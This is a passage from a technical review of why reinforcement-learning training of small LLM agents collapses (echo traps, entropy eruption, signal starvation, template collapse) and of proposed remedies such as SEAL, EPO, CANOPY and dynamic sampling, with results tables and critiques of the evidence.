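For *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained agents in four environments, three of them deliberately simple. In Bandit, the agent makes a single choice between a safe option and a risky one. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery grid full of holes, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In these three environments, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and allowed up to five turns and ten moves per attempt. In the fourth, the simulated shopping site WebShop, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model.

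On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. Early in the Bandit runs, the model reasoned in varied ways about which option would give a higher reward, but later it repeated nearly the same words every time. Wang and colleagues call this failure the **Echo Trap**. The model learns from its own text, so a phrase that happened to precede a reward becomes more common in the next batch and displaces other reasoning.

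The table shows when events occurred, and its reward figures come from PPO runs. Reward spread is the standard deviation of rewards among attempts from the same starting point.

| Environment | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
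| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

On FrozenLake, the agent kept a near-optimal score for about 50 training steps after its attempts had lost most of their variety. Wang and colleagues found that training was unlikely to recover after a gradient spike, which occurs when the gradient from a single batch implies a very large change in the weights.

PPO's critic delayed the collapse on Bandit and Sokoban but didn't prevent it. On FrozenLake, GRPO was more stable, probably because outcomes on slippery ice are hard for a critic to predict. Both algorithms succeeded on WebShop, but those runs lasted only 100 steps. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO runs on WebShop crashed with both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, even without the KL penalty or with more diverse batches.

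The agents also reasoned less as training went on. In Sokoban, their reasoning fell from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, and agents trained without any written reasoning often did just as well. The reward depended on the outcome, so sound reasoning earned no more than unsound reasoning followed by a good move.

### Keeping only the unpredictable starting points

Wang and colleagues' main remedy is to rank the starting points by reward spread at each step and train only on those with the widest spread. On FrozenLake with PPO, ordinary training stayed stable for about 100 steps. Keeping the top 75% of starting points extended this to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% avoided the collapse entirely. Filtering helped less with GRPO.

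The groups that the filter discards can harm training more than they help it. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts earn 0 and the other earns −0.1 for a formatting mistake. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the badly formatted attempt gets an advantage of −3.75, the same as a single failure in a group with 15 successes. With PPO, if every attempt from a starting point is sure to earn the same reward, any non-zero advantage comes from critic error.

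The full method, StarPO-S, keeps only the 25% of starting points whose rewards vary most, removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.28. It delayed collapse and improved final success rates. Filtering made little difference on WebShop, where rewards varied widely anyway. On FrozenLake, filtering can select starting points whose rewards vary by chance, because the same moves can earn different rewards depending on where the agent slips.

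### Updates that leak between similar states

An agent can keep a bad habit even when rewards penalize it. In the earlier example, training on other situations kept pushing the agent to click "Buy Now" too soon. Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as heating food and putting it away. They took two recorded situations and the action chosen in each, updated the model on one pair for a single gradient step, and measured how the probability of the action in the other pair changed. The effect was noticeable, and strongest when the two actions were the same and only the situations differed.

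They call this **gradient coupling**. ALFWorld is especially prone to it because the agent has few actions to choose from, and its training examples were much more alike than solutions to grade-school math problems.

Their main example is repetition, which was more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so GRPO should have discouraged it. Yet the model did not become less confident in repeating itself, and the share of repetitions that it made consistently (in five out of ten trials) grew. In their analysis, the probabilities of a good action and a similar bad one can rise together until the good one is nearly certain and its effect on the bad one weakens.

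Their remedy, generative classification disentanglement (GCD), trains the model on a second task, judging in words whether an action was good. To do this well, the model needs to represent good actions differently from bad ones that look similar, which should weaken the coupling. They also summarise the model's critiques of its own mistakes as warnings and add these to the prompt. The warnings are meant to make a flaw rare enough for the ordinary penalty to control it.

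With GRPO, GCD raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's success rate from 86.7% to 89.8% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and from 69.7% to 81.5% on unfamiliar task categories. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 89.7% to 92.0%. Measurements of coupling during training also showed a clearer separation between good and bad actions. However, DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, helped label the actions, so some of the gain may come from the extra information in those labels.

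### Cyclical entropy eruption

Leakage can also work in the opposite direction, when penalties for failed attempts make successful ones less likely. Li and colleagues use this to explain why their agents' entropy repeatedly rose sharply and then fell. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with a search engine, using GRPO and GiGPO, a method from Feng and colleagues.

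Training begins with *entropy descent*, in which the agent learns to write valid tool calls and probability moves from many kinds of malformed output to a few valid forms. An attempt earns a reward only if it is both valid and correct. Suppose 10% of attempts are valid, 50% would be correct if format didn't matter, and the two are independent. The success rate is then 5%. Raising validity by one percentage point raises the success rate by 0.5 points, while raising correctness by one point raises it by only 0.1. If both are equally easy to improve, the agent will mostly learn format first.

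*Entropy eruption* comes next. Once most attempts are valid, the representations of successful and failed attempts in the network's last hidden layer overlap. Li and colleagues connect this overlap to rising entropy in three lemmas.

As in the earlier definition of a strategy, the dot product gᵢ · gⱼ of the log-probability gradients of attempts i and j measures how strongly they reinforce each other. It is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each attempt, and the output layer's contribution to each pair is:

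[(e − p) · (e′ − p′)] × (h · h′)

Here h and h′ are the hidden states at the two positions, and p and p′ are the model's token probabilities there. The vectors e and e′ have a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Similar hidden states make h · h′ large, so an update to one attempt strongly affects the other. The network's other layers add another term.

The direction of the effect depends on the chosen tokens as well as on similarity. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The bracket equals 0.02 if both attempts choose the likely option and 1.62 if both choose the unlikely one. If they choose differently, it is −0.18, so penalizing one attempt helps the other. Penalties therefore harm successful attempts most when those attempts share improbable tokens with failed ones.

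The next lemma describes what a whole group does to its members. In a small update, the log-probability of attempt i changes at a rate proportional to:

Σⱼ Aⱼ (gᵢ · gⱼ)

In the earlier group of one success and three failures, the advantages were 1.5 and −0.5. Suppose the success has a gradient of length 1, each failure has a gradient of length 1.5, and the cosine similarity between any two is 0.8. The dot product between the success and each failure is then 1.2. The success gains 1.5 from its own advantage and loses 3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 because of the failures, so it becomes less likely even though it was the only attempt that earned a reward. The failures also become less likely, and the lost probability goes to text that the agent did not sample.

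The lemma itself covers the group's average log-probability. A corollary shows that every attempt loses probability, as in this example, if all the gradients point in similar directions and those of the failures are sufficiently longer than those of the successes.

The remaining lemma applies the earlier covariance rule to whole attempts. Valid attempts are now the most probable, so entropy rises when they lose probability.

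Li and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The log-probability of valid attempts fell on all three tasks, most on WebShop. Just before an eruption in one WebShop run, the gradients of low-scoring attempts overlapped more with the rest of their group than the gradients of high-scoring attempts did. Afterwards, this pattern was much weaker and had partly reversed. During eruptions, agents also repeated more sentences and more often selected product options that were not on the page.

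*Entropy subsidence* follows because a more random policy produces more varied attempts. Their hidden states overlap less, so penalties for failures do less damage to successes, and training can again make correct attempts more likely. The policy then concentrates on the successes it found while it was more random. This makes its attempts alike again, which restores the conditions for another eruption.

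An eruption can leave lasting damage. An agent that repeats itself throughout an attempt but still buys the right product earns the full reward, so training reinforces the repetition along with the purchase. The repetition can then persist or even grow after entropy has fallen. In the worst case, the reward for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WebShop fell to zero after an eruption.

### A decline without recovery

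Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) had already described much of the same mechanism in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. At first, the probability the models assigned to correct responses barely changed while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, this probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply, entropy surged, and the gradients exploded.

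Starting each time from the same checkpoint, they also applied a single GRPO update for one question and checked how the likelihood of that question's correct responses changed. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made those responses less likely for more than half of the questions.

By training step 140, about 60% of failed attempts opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. GRPO penalized those useful searches along with the rest of each attempt.

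Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, penalizes drops in the probability of an action in a response, and applies the penalty only to the tokens responsible. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score by 45.2% relative to ordinary GRPO, and the larger model's by 37.1%. Much of this gain probably comes from avoiding the collapse.

### Separating successes from failures

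Li and colleagues' remedy, Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning (SEAL), trains the agent with a small classifier that reads the hidden state at each token and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. The classifier's error is added to the training loss, which pushes the hidden states of successful and failed attempts apart. The finished agent doesn't need the classifier. The table shows success rates in per cent for GRPO.

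| Model | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with SEAL | WebShop | WebShop with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 82.60 | 89.31 | 0.00 | 79.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 87.17 | 94.42 | 73.04 | 81.25 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.05 | 95.73 | 63.28 | 77.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 80.98 | 83.79 | 76.95 | 80.08 |

The rise from 0% to 79.69% shows that SEAL can prevent a total collapse, but it is a poor estimate of SEAL's usual benefit. The same Llama model reached 75.00% on WebShop with GiGPO and no SEAL, so changing how advantages are assigned was also enough to avoid the collapse.

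Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with three random seeds. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average success rate on WebShop rose from 67.11% to 76.95%. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by only 0.78 points on WebShop and 1.20 on ALFWorld, both less than the reported variation between runs.

SEAL's labels are also crude, because every token in a failed attempt counts as a failure, even those in a good opening search. The classifier therefore has to separate some actions that should look the same. LLDS avoids this by protecting the probability of good actions without labelling the steps that came before them.

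### One set of weights for every turn

Entropy can also swing without following such a clear cycle. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Tasks can take more than 30 turns, and the reward comes only at the end. Entropy fluctuated severely while the reward stagnated.

They attribute the swings to the use of the same weights at every turn. An agent might benefit from exploring early in a task and acting predictably later, but an update that makes its early turns more random also affects the late ones. A change in one turn also helps create the context the agent has to respond to in the next.

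To test this, they gave early turns a larger entropy bonus than late turns. Early-turn entropy was almost the same as in a run with equal bonuses, which supports their explanation. The evidence for late turns is less clear, because the paper describes the late-turn curves as nearly identical but elsewhere says that entropy fell too quickly under the unequal bonuses.

Their method, Entropy-regularized Policy Optimization (EPO), combines an ordinary entropy bonus with a penalty for straying too far from the run's own history. Let H̄ be the average entropy over all previous training steps. A token with entropy H incurs the penalty:

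max(0, κₗH̄ − H) + max(0, H − κᵣH̄)

With κₗ = 0.5, κᵣ = 1.5 and H̄ = 1, entropy between 0.5 and 1.5 is not penalized. A token with an entropy of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.2, and one with an entropy of 2 gets a penalty of 0.5. The weight on this penalty starts at twice its long-run value and falls to within 5% of that value by the middle of training.

Xu and colleagues describe a method that keeps entropy between a floor and a ceiling, but their listed settings (κₗ = 0 and κᵣ = 2) put the floor at zero. Entropy can't be negative, so the floor had no effect. The experiments tested an entropy bonus with a cap on unusually high entropy, and they provide little evidence about whether a floor would prevent collapse.

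The table shows average success rates (%) after the runs levelled off, on task types the agents had seen in training.

| Setting | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO, 7B | 38.4 | 96.8 |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO, 7B | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| ALFWorld, PPO, 3B | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO, 3B | 63.3 | 75.8 |

EPO helped greatly in one case, moderately in another, and barely in the other two. PPO's score on ALFWorld, averaged over each seed's best result, fell from 95.8% to 85.4% with EPO. On ScienceWorld, the researchers also chose the averaging period separately for each run, which makes the comparison less reliable. The cap seems to matter there, because PPO with only the entropy bonus levelled off at 50% to 60%.

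They also argue that the total deviation in entropy over T turns can grow in proportion to T², but only in proportion to T if entropy stays within the corridor. For example, if every turn adds one unit of drift, the deviations are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which total 55 over ten turns, compared with 10 if each stays at 1. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because a model's finite vocabulary caps its entropy.

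### Rolling back a research agent

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered the opposite problem in a much longer task. In *Long-MDR*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to research questions by searching the web and inspecting images. They first fine-tuned it on about 27,000 demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, they raised the limit on tool turns from 25 to 50 after step 5, and to 75 after step 15.

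Later in training, entropy fell sharply, the reward stopped improving, and the agent kept using the same few research strategies. In a long search, early choices determine which sources and leads the agent can reach later, so a small loss of randomness in those choices can remove many possible trajectories.

Falling entropy is normal while an agent is learning, so Tai and colleagues intervene only if the reward has also stalled. Their rule compares moving averages of entropy H and outcome score a at the current step u with those from w steps earlier:

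H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

If both conditions hold for several consecutive checks, they restore the weights and the optimiser state from before the collapse, then resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. If they only added a bonus to the collapsed policy, training would resume from the same narrow behaviour.

They restarted their run from step 20 with the entropy bonus set to 0.005 and the learning rate cut by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the agent had a higher validation score than in the original run. Collecting the attempts for one step took up to 36 minutes, so abandoning an unproductive run early can save a lot of time.

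This is encouraging, but it is a single rescue followed for five steps. The researchers changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so the result doesn't show which helped. Scores also depend heavily on how many turns the agent is allowed. On BrowseComp-V³, a visual browsing benchmark, they report 42.3% with a 75-turn limit and 35.7% with a 50-turn limit.

### Why entropy falls in some runs and rises in others

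Total entropy can rise or fall under gradient coupling, because the coupling can strengthen one bad action while the rest of the policy becomes more or less random. The other accounts differ as follows.

| Account | Model and task | Training on demonstrations first | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.5B, simple games | No | Falls in the Echo Trap, but rises or jumps in some GRPO runs |
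| Deng and colleagues | 3B and 7B, search | No | Rises until collapse |
| Li and colleagues | 1B to 7B, chores, shopping and search | Llama models only | Falls, then rises and falls repeatedly |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B, science experiments | No | Swings |
| Tai and colleagues | 9B, web research | Yes | Falls |

Format learning explains the early fall in entropy in Li and colleagues' runs. When they trained Llama models on agent demonstrations before reinforcement learning, the fall was much shorter or almost absent. Those models still had eruptions later, so entropy can rise even when a model has already learned the format.

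Problems with output format can also cause a collapse. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on tasks that require several tool calls. Fragments of tool-call syntax began to appear in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ordinary replies. Eventually it produced little more than the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn. The model had not lost the underlying skill, since it still performed reasonably well in tests that used a different format. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations before reinforcement learning prevented this collapse, but the other model, Qwen3-1.7B, still sometimes collapsed even with this step.

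Model size doesn't separate the runs where entropy rose from those where it fell, either. Wang and colleagues saw both with the same 0.5-billion-parameter model. At the largest sizes, entropy rose in 7-billion-parameter models and fell in a 9-billion-parameter one, but those runs also differed in task, algorithm and starting point. No algorithm was consistently more stable. PPO was comparatively stable in search tasks, but it was the method with the severe swings on ScienceWorld.

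The task probably matters because it affects how similar the attempts are and how often they succeed. But the task can't explain all the differences, since WebShop alone produced stable training, crashes and repeated eruptions. Training length may explain some of them, as several of these failures appeared late.

The balance between rewards and penalties is a more promising explanation. Entropy should fall when updates mostly reinforce actions that are already common, and rise when penalties for failures also weaken the common successful actions. This fits Jin and colleagues' runs on mathematics problems, where entropy collapsed without negative updates and rose without positive ones. None of the agent studies tested the explanation directly by varying this balance while keeping the model and task fixed.

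### Warning signs before the score falls

Reward spread gave about 50 steps' warning on FrozenLake and none on Sokoban. It can also give a false alarm. If each attempt earns 1 or 0, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is 0.50 at a success rate of 50% and 0.22 at both 5% and 95%. A fall in spread can therefore mean that the agent has mastered the task, so the spread is informative only alongside the average reward.

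The probability of correct responses may be more useful to monitor when entropy rises. In Deng and colleagues' search agents, this probability fell for about 60 steps while the reward was improving. The number of valid searches and response length hardly changed, so neither would have revealed the problem.

In other collapses, longer output is the clearer sign. In *C3* (2026), the success rate of a WebShop agent trained with PPO and rewards for intermediate steps fell from 69.0% to 11.2% late in training. Its average text per turn grew by 42%, mostly because its final reasoning became long and repetitive and hit the length limit. The agent searched about as often as before, and its rate of invalid actions stayed fairly stable. *T2PO* (2026) similarly links collapse to overlong reasoning and to repeated turns that make no progress.

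An agent's reasoning can stay varied even when the agent ignores its current task, and entropy may not reveal this failure, which *RAGEN-2* (2026) calls template collapse. An agent can also vary its wording while repeating the same clicks, so it is useful to count distinct actions as well as measure entropy.

### From small agents to larger ones

All of these results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. In Wang and colleagues' simple games, attempts end after ten moves, and even their improved 0.5-billion-parameter agent solved only about 21% of Sokoban and FrozenLake tasks. Larger models did much better on Bandit and WebShop but only slightly better on the two grid games, so scale may help most on tasks where a model can use knowledge from pretraining.

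The equations for gradient overlap hold for a network of any size, but how strongly successful and failed attempts overlap may change with size. A larger model might distinguish them better and so be less affected by the overlap. SEAL's small gains on the 7-billion-parameter model are consistent with that, but also with a classifier that helps large models less. Longer tasks could offset any benefit of size, because two attempts may share dozens of good steps before one of them fails.

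The specific thresholds are the least likely to transfer. The number of steps between a warning and a collapse depends on the learning rate, the batch size and how much the agent has already learned, so developers of larger agents would have to measure it again in their own runs.

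## How success rates decide which tasks still give a learning signal

GRPO learns nothing from a task if all the attempts in its group succeed or all of them fail, because each reward then equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. In the mathematics run that failed under Clip-Cov, most updates around the failure contained no group with both successful and unsuccessful attempts.

### The chance of a mixed group

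Suppose the agent completes a task with probability p, and its G attempts are independent. All of them succeed with probability pᴳ and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, so the chance of a mixed group is:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate p | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 48% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
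| 0.98 | 15% | 48% | 73% |

The agent learns as little from a task it almost always solves as from one it almost never solves. Sampling more attempts helps in both cases, but at a success rate of 0.002, even 64 attempts usually all fail and leave the agent nothing to learn from.

### How updates move the success rates

The success rate depends on the current policy, so every update can change it on every task, including tasks that gave no signal. To first order, one batch changes the success rate on task B by:

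Δp(B) ≈ η Σⱼ Aⱼ (gⱼ · ∇p(B))

Here η is the step size, gⱼ is again the log-probability gradient of attempt j, and the sum runs over all attempts at all tasks in the batch. Attempts from groups that are not mixed contribute nothing to the sum because their advantages are zero. Any effect of the update on the other tasks therefore comes from attempts at the tasks that are currently mixed.

Suppose a shopping agent succeeds half the time on instructions that specify one option and 2% of the time on instructions that specify three. If it learns from the easy instructions to check options before buying, p on the hard ones might rise to 0.05, which would increase their chance of producing a mixed group of eight from 15% to 34%. If it learns to buy quickly instead, p might fall to 0.002. The average wait for a hard instruction's first mixed group would then grow from about 7 visits to about 63.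 Early failure sustains itself because the tasks that most need correction contribute nothing to the update until they produce a mixed group.

Saturation is easier to recover from. If p slips from 0.99 to 0.90, the chance of a mixed group of eight rises from 8% to 57%, so new failures bring back the signal that corrects them. But as long as p stays near 1, the reward doesn't favour one successful route over another. For example, if an agent always buys the right shirt but makes four unnecessary clicks first, the reward doesn't train it to drop them. Saturation also leaves fewer groups to learn from. If 14 of 16 instructions are saturated, the reward gradient comes entirely from the other two and is noisier. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of mathematics problems for which every sampled answer was correct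 kept rising during training.

### Signal starvation and policy drift

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that these dynamics explain why small open models seemed to stop improving when trained only on final outcomes. They studied AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps for tasks such as shopping, payments and email. An agent operates the apps by writing and running Python code. Earlier projects had used eight or fewer attempts per task. Some dropped the hardest tasks after finding that they harmed training, and others added rewards for partial progress.

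Pu and colleagues call the first problem *signal starvation*. Hard tasks seldom produce mixed groups, and the few they produce give erratic gradients. If one attempt out of G succeeds, its advantage is √(G − 1) and each failure's is −1/√(G − 1), using the population standard deviation. With eight attempts, these are 2.65 and −0.38, so one lucky attempt dominates the group's gradient. At p = 0.05, 83% of mixed groups of eight contain just one success, compared with 40% of mixed groups of 32.

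Their remedy is to choose the group size from a pilot run. For a small success rate p and a target chance τ of a mixed group, the required size is roughly:

G ≥ log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p)

For a target of 80%, this gives 32 attempts at p = 0.05 and 80 at p = 0.02.

The second problem is *policy drift*, in which the distribution the policy samples from moves away from the one the update assumes. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, so a long run revisits them many times. Pu and colleagues name four causes of drift, and their training protocol, CANOPY, has a remedy for each.

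| Cause | Remedy in CANOPY |
|---|---|
| Repeated training on the same tasks narrows the policy | A weak KL penalty (weight 0.0001) towards the base model |
| Several updates reuse one batch of attempts | One update per batch |
| Averaging the loss within each attempt first shrinks the weight of tokens in long attempts | A single average over all the agent's own tokens |
| Partial-credit rewards are imperfect measures of success | A reward of 1 if every test passes, and 0 otherwise |

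The third cause matters because long attempts often contain recoveries from errors. If one attempt has 2,000 tokens and another has 20,000, averaging within attempts gives each token in the longer attempt a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one.

CANOPY makes 32 attempts at each of the 90 tasks before every update and keeps the hardest tasks. It also discards attempts that ended because of a server fault, which would otherwise look like failures by the agent.

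### CANOPY's results on AppWorld

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 90 updates with a limit of 50 turns per attempt, and also tested it with a limit of 100. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four test runs. Test-Challenge includes apps that never appear in training.

| Model and turn limit | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 100 turns | 32.4 | 19.7 |
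| CANOPY, 50 turns | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| CANOPY, 100 turns | 83.2 | 66.1 |

A single run submitted in February 2026 scored 86.9% and 67.6%, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard. The next-best trained model in Pu and colleagues' comparison, also based on Qwen3-14B, scored 75.2% on Test-Normal. Some systems built around much larger closed models scored higher. Pu and colleagues also point out that one CANOPY run beat the base model's best-of-four score of 58.9%. They conclude that training added abilities that resampling can't reach, but four attempts are too few to establish that.

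They then retrained the model six times, changing one ingredient each time.

| Version | Test-Normal (%) | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 79.5 | 0.217 |
| Partial-credit reward | 77.7 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within attempts first | 74.1 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per task | 63.1 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | 0.036 |

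The training logs are consistent with the starvation account. Groups with only failures disappeared within about 10 updates, groups with only successes later dominated, and the hardest tasks kept producing a mix of successes and failures the longest. Removing those tasks lowered performance by six points, the opposite of what earlier projects found with small groups. The KL penalty made little difference in the first half of training. After about update 70, entropy collapsed in the run without the penalty, and progress on the development tasks stalled.

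The two largest effects are also the hardest to interpret. The version with eight attempts saw only a quarter as many trajectories, so its 16-point drop reflects both fewer mixed groups and less data overall. Making two updates per batch doubled the number of updates, halved the data behind each one, and made the second slightly off-policy. Pu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They estimate the noise from testing at about half a point, but this excludes variation between training runs, and they trained each version only once.

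Server reliability mattered about as much as the algorithm. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before the environment was stabilised, and comparable methods reached 73% to 74% afterwards. A false failure can make a saturated group look mixed and penalize a correct attempt, which corrupts the learning signal when little of it is left.

The approach also worked on software repair, raising the share of issues Qwen3.5-9B resolved in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real code repositories, from 31.3% to 47.9%. Pu and colleagues kept the same principles but changed the settings, using 16 attempts per task and a KL penalty 100 times as strong. In both domains the base model already solved a fair share of tasks, so CANOPY provides good evidence about tasks that are hard but occasionally solved, and little about tasks at p = 0.

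### Template collapse

A batch with few mixed groups can still change the policy, because KL penalties and entropy bonuses don't depend on the rewards. *RAGEN-2* argues that these terms can then make an agent's reasoning lose its connection to the task. The argument splits the variety of the agent's reasoning Z, given the inputs X, into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total entropy of the reasoning across all inputs. The *conditional entropy* H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for a fixed input. The *mutual information* I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

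Suppose an agent is told to buy either a shirt or sneakers, with equal probability. At first it picks at random between two lines of reasoning about the item it was told to buy. Total entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39, half of it conditional entropy and half mutual information between instruction and reasoning. Later it picks at random from four generic lines, such as "I should compare the options carefully", whatever the instruction. Total entropy is still 1.39, but conditional entropy has doubled and mutual information has fallen to zero. This is **template collapse**, and an ordinary entropy log would show it as increased variety.

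To estimate mutual information during training, the researchers use the model being trained, with no second model, to compute how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch. One measure is how often reasoning is most probable under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, this would happen only 1.6% of the time if the reasoning were fully generic. In their unfiltered runs, mutual information fell before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high.

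If advantages are rewards minus the group mean, the length of the task gradient for input x is at most a constant times √Var(R | x), the standard deviation of the rewards. Reward variance does not limit the regularisation gradient, which comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with variance while the regularisation gradient stayed about the same size. Regularisation therefore dominates the update when reward variance is low enough.

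The bound applies less directly to standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation inflates the gradient of low-variance groups. The two regularisers also differ, since an entropy bonus rewards variety regardless of the input, while a KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning may depend heavily on the input. This difference could explain why CANOPY's weak KL penalty helped most late in training, when few groups were mixed, though neither project tested this.

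Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information is the better monitor, but it still leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. In one experiment, keeping only the 8 best and 8 worst attempts per prompt raised success on the box-pushing game Sokoban from 12.9% to 16.8%, even though the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

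### Filtering by reward variance

To address this, *RAGEN-2* ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a given share of the total variance, usually 90%. This filter keeps fewer prompts as more become saturated, whereas the original RAGEN filter kept a fixed share. The table shows peak success rates (%) without and with filtering for Qwen2.5 models on two grid games, a mathematics task and the Countdown number game.

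| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| 3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| 7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

Filtering also cut the time per step by 26% to 41% in a Sokoban test, because fewer groups entered the gradient calculation.

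In a more direct test, researchers trained four models on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. From the highest quarter to the lowest, the models reached 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The main drop is between the upper and lower halves, though the researchers describe the decline as steady.

The filter helps most when prompts differ greatly in variance. In two Sokoban settings, the standard deviation of the prompts' variances was larger than their mean, and filtering improved performance by 3.2 and 4.6 points. In a FrozenLake setting, the standard deviation was a third of the mean, and filtering lowered performance by 5 points. The benefit on FrozenLake also shrank when most of the movement was random.

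### Dynamic sampling

Filtering out groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect leaves fewer groups to train on. *DAPO* introduced **dynamic sampling**, which replaces the discarded groups by sampling new problems until the batch is full of groups with both correct and incorrect answers. This controls the success rate p by training the model mainly on problems of intermediate difficulty for its current policy. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same rule to an agent that searches over several turns.

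DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems and added its techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain. It required more sampling, but total training time hardly changed because the model needed fewer updates and, according to DAPO, a few very long answers usually determine how long a batch takes.

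Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that dynamic sampling affects penalties and credit unevenly on hard problems. At a success rate of p = 0.1 with eight attempts, it multiplies the average penalty on a wrong answer by 1.92 but leaves the average credit for a correct one almost unchanged. This happens because 48% of wrong answers come from groups with no correct answer, where their advantage is zero. Dynamic sampling discards those groups, which removes the zeros from the average.

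They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen and makes poor use of the rare correct ones. The theorem doesn't establish this, because filtering leaves the advantages within each mixed group unchanged, so the positive and negative ones still balance. There is stronger evidence for their remedy, which doubles the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half are correct. With two Qwen3 models, it beat GRPO, DAPO and another variant, GSPO, by about five points on average across seven mathematics benchmarks.

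### What it costs to keep hard tasks

Filtering by variance discards the hardest tasks unless the agent samples more attempts. *AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts dynamic sampling needs. For group size G and success rate p, the expected number of attempts per usable group is G divided by the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. This is about 1/p when Gp is small. With groups of eight, it is about 8 attempts at p = 0.5, 54 at p = 0.02 and 503 at p = 0.002. A sampler that moves on to another task after an unusable group will accept the easiest of these tasks 62 times as often as the hardest.

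A filter that ranks groups by reward variance can discard a rare success. In a group of 16 attempts, a single success gives a variance of 0.06, and an even split between success and failure gives 0.27. If a batch holds seven evenly split groups and one with a single success, the seven account for more than 90% of the total variance, so a filter with a 90% cutoff drops the eighth.

One way to use less compute is to vary the number of attempts per task. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that samples in stages and stops once a correct answer appears. If none appears, it substitutes a correct answer from earlier in training, when one exists. If the model has never solved the task, the learning signal has to come from another source, such as a guided trajectory.

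Another option is to make the hard tasks easier for the policy before training on them. Li and colleagues sorted picture-based Sudoku puzzles into 12 tiers by size and difficulty. Their scheduler trains on a tier only while the model solves 30% to 80% of its puzzles. If several tiers qualify, it picks the one with the highest success rate, so the model improves on one tier before moving to a harder one.

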